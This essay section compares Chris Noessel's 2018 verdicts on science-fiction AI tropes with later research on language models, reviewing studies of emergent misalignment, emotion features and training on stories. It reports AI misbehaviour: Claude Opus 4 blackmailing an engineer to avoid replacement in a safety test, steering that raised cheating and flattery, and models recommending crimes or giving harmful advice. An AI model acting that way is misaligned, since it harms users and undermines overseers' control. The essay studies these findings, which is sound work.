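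Noessel had partly answered this in 2018, when he argued that audiences draw lessons about AI from a story whatever its author meant. Hermann's account gives him some support, because she says that understanding the metaphors takes familiarity with the genre, which casual viewers may lack. Yet in their experiment, Young and Carpenter found the link between science fiction and opinion among the most devoted fans, who should be best at reading these films as metaphors.

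Noessel also concedes that science fiction can be powerful when it uses the future to illustrate present problems, and one of his headings is "Some stories are really about us". His milder remedy, teaching audiences to recognise tropes, is close to what Hermann wants.

Hermann and Noessel differ more over which dangers are real. The dangers Hermann lists are all things that governments and companies do to people with AI, such as scoring, manipulation, discrimination and surveillance. Noessel's expert recommendations cover many of these, as well as machines whose own goals conflict with human ones. He can therefore value *Colossus* as a warning about AI, while Hermann thinks a literal reading of such a film distracts people from the real risks.

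## Have AI systems since 2018 borne out his verdicts?

Noessel put most of the items on his pure fiction list because he thought an AI will mostly be what people program it to be. The chatbots and AI agents that have since come into wide use run on large language models, which developers train on data rather than write rule by rule.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents such as novels, news articles and forum threads continue. Predicting what a person in a text will do next takes some idea of what that person wants and believes, so the model learns to imitate many characters, real and fictional. In post-training, developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the answers they prefer.

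Marks and colleagues think that post-training mainly selects and refines a character the model has already learned, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, developers shape the Assistant by choosing examples, and some of its traits come from text that other people wrote for other purposes.

### Evil with a cause that nobody chose

Noessel held that an evil AI would be evil because of how people made it. In 2025, Betley and co-authors gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

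Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and co-authors presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

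OpenAI researchers produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and personal finance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice was asked for ways to make money quickly and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting cash. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after the training, using a tool that separates the activity into 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Ten features most strongly controlled the bad behaviour, above all one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. Further training on about 200 examples of good behaviour also removed the misalignment caused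 by the insecure code.

Nadaf found that the relevant structure already exists in a 14-billion-parameter model before the bad training starts. Blocking it throughout the training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being taught. In Nadaf's runs with insecure code, the security-course version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the plain version, so the contrast that Betley and co-authors found may not hold for smaller models.

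These results support Noessel's demand for a cause. The misalignment came from particular training data, and researchers could create it, trace it and reverse it. But the results weaken his confidence that designers decide how an AI turns out, because Betley and co-authors chose the insecure code without intending the admiration for dictators that followed. Noessel also mocked films for "goofy cause-and-effect", and in 2018 he would surely have counted a script in which bad car advice makes a computer favor bank robbery as an example.

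His verdict on machines that learn to value life needs a similar adjustment. He wrote that people would program good goals from the start. In practice, developers teach a model values with examples, and they can use better examples to correct a model that has gone wrong. This is still very different from *Chappie*, because people have to choose the examples deliberately.

### Emotion concepts and felt emotions

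Noessel rejected sudden sentience but expected that an AI could gradually develop "something resembling emotions" if people programmed it to evolve. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues report something that fits his phrase. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who feels that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity on these stories and isolated a pattern for each emotion.

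The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. Changing only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain changed their activity. The patterns also affect what the model does. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used the choices to score each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern on an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. Other patterns changed how often the model used blackmail or flattery, or cheated on its tasks.

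Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply any subjective experience. A model that predicts human writing needs a concept of fear, because frightened people act differently from calm ones. That concept can influence the model's output without the model feeling afraid. The patterns do not by themselves track any one character's state, including the Assistant's. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the word "functional", comparing Anthropic's findings with what emotions do in living things.

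Emotional talk is even weaker evidence, because a model can describe feelings or experiences it doesn't have. Marks and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that Claude writes of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person, and described the blazer and tie it was supposedly wearing. Marks and colleagues attribute such remarks to the many humans in the training text.

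The lightning strike in *Stealth* therefore remains fiction. But Noessel's alternative, that programmers would design an AI to develop emotions, isn't quite what happened either. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward emotional language. Claude's emotion concepts appear to be a by-product of learning to predict what people write.

His verdict on AI that wants to become human holds up better. In the vending-machine case, a model talked as if it were already human, which is different from wanting to become human. His reason for the verdict is weaker, since a model trained on stories could imitate a character like Data, whose wish to be human makes sense mainly as drama.

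Noessel has not changed his mind about treating machines as people. In Sci-fi Interfaces' *Fritzes 2026 bonus award* (2026), he gave *M3GAN 2.0*, a film about a killer robot doll who returns to fight another robot, a prize for its portrayal of AI assistants. He wrote that the scriptwriters "did their homework", citing their allusions to a real scanner bug and to the paperclip thought experiment, in which a machine told to make paperclips pursues that goal at everyone's expense.

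But he disliked that the villain is the man who wants to regulate or eliminate AI, and he wished that the film "didn't valorize AI as equivalent to humans". He added that there was already enough "LeMoinian panic" about language models, alluding to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient. When a girl in the film asks M3GAN how she can feel anything, the robot asks whether the girl can explain why *she* feels things. Noessel treats the reply as an example of how an assistant might prompt reflection. It is also a fair philosophical point, but a machine that has learned from human conversation could make it without feeling anything.

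### Citizens and legal persons

Noessel set aside the two citizenship themes because general AI was "a long way off" and questions of legal status would have no practical relevance until it was close. That timing has since changed considerably. A single language model now gives medical advice, writes code and helps with household repairs, so whether or not it counts as general AI, it is not narrow AI in Noessel's sense. Learning can also carry over between domains in unwelcome ways, as emergent misalignment shows.

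Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. These laws reject the idea of AI citizens, but they also show that legislators considered the question concrete enough to settle before there was agreement on it.

In 2025 Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare, to study whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account. That August it let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. The company presented this as a precaution under uncertainty and did not say that the models could suffer.

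Noessel was right that nobody would soon have to decide whether an AI may run for office, but wrong to expect that the earlier questions, about moral obligations and legal status, would wait until then. If he compiled his manifestos today, he could easily find one that matches "AI will be 'special' citizens", the most common theme on his list.

### Passing as human

His rejection of "AI will not be able to fool us" has held up best. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of Alan Turing's 1950 test in which participants talked with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56%, which was not significantly different from chance. GPT-4o, the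 baseline, reached 21%, about the same as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Noessel argued that people are easy to fool because they want to believe or are thinking about something else. Jones and Bergen's participants knew that one of their partners was a machine and were trying to identify it, so the result goes further than his claim.

Researchers disagree about how much such results establish. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. They consider it premature to claim that language models pass the test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) points out that the tests models had passed were in English, with participants in the United States and an elaborate prompt written by the researchers. Its own test was in Finnish, with participants in Finland, and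 the model passed.

People can evidently still spot a machine under some conditions, but Jones and Bergen's result is enough to refute the theme Noessel rejected, that they always will.

### Stories as training data

Noessel worried about what films teach their viewers. He did not consider that AI systems might learn from the same stories. Pre-training text includes novels, plot summaries and fan pages about hostile machines.

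The best-known case is a safety test of Claude Opus 4. According to Fortune (2025), the testers gave the model information that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had built the scenario to leave it only two real options, blackmail or going offline.

Anthropic later blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account, puts more of the blame on gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what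 it had learned about how AIs behave. Kutasov and colleagues think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

They offer two kinds of evidence. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character it was trained to play. They also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

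However, good stories about AI could reduce misbehaviour even if bad stories had not caused it. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma cut misbehaviour across three such tests to about 1%, although those conversations contain no stories about AI. Some failures are also not much like film plots. The newer cases in Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, include models that helped with fraud and coached whistleblowers.

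Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea more directly by training small models from scratch on different text. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action:

| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% |
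| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% |

The text about AI that models were trained on clearly affected their answers, but the evidence that hostile stories do harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% hardly shows a preference for bad behaviour. The extra text about misaligned AI made no difference on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After post-training, the model trained on that extra text behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

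The experiment also can't isolate the effect of fiction, because Tice and colleagues removed general discussion of AI along with villains such as HAL, and the text they have in mind includes technical work on AI safety. Noessel's manifestos are also about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues report that when researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". That goal comes from a thought experiment made famous by Nick Bostrom, who wrote one of the manifestos.

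Tice and colleagues had little success with classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Short documents about what an AI should do in a crisis worked much better. They suggest that too much of a novel is plot and scenery. Kutasov and colleagues got better results from stories that describe a character's reasons and inner state, though with much more capable models.

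In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activate the features behind emergent misalignment. They found many texts about villains and domination, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites. Training models on these texts did not reliably make them misaligned, and often made them incoherent. But training on artificial questions and answers based on the same texts did produce misalignment, in up to 10% of answers. One possible explanation is that models learn about villains from fiction, and later training connects the villain to the Assistant.

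Stories can affect a model even when they contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The retrained model did the same in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. It also picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful characters were more like the Assistant. The stories were artificial and concentrated, so novels and scripts scattered through ordinary training text may have much less influence.

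Anthropic names HAL 9000 and the Terminator as "concerning baggage" for an AI and wants developers to create better role models. If *Story Imprinting* is a guide, HAL may be the more worrying of the two because he is much more like an AI assistant: he is polite, competent and helpful until he turns on his crew. Noessel counted *2001* among the shows most in line with the science, so a film that gives viewers a sound warning could still be a bad example for a model.
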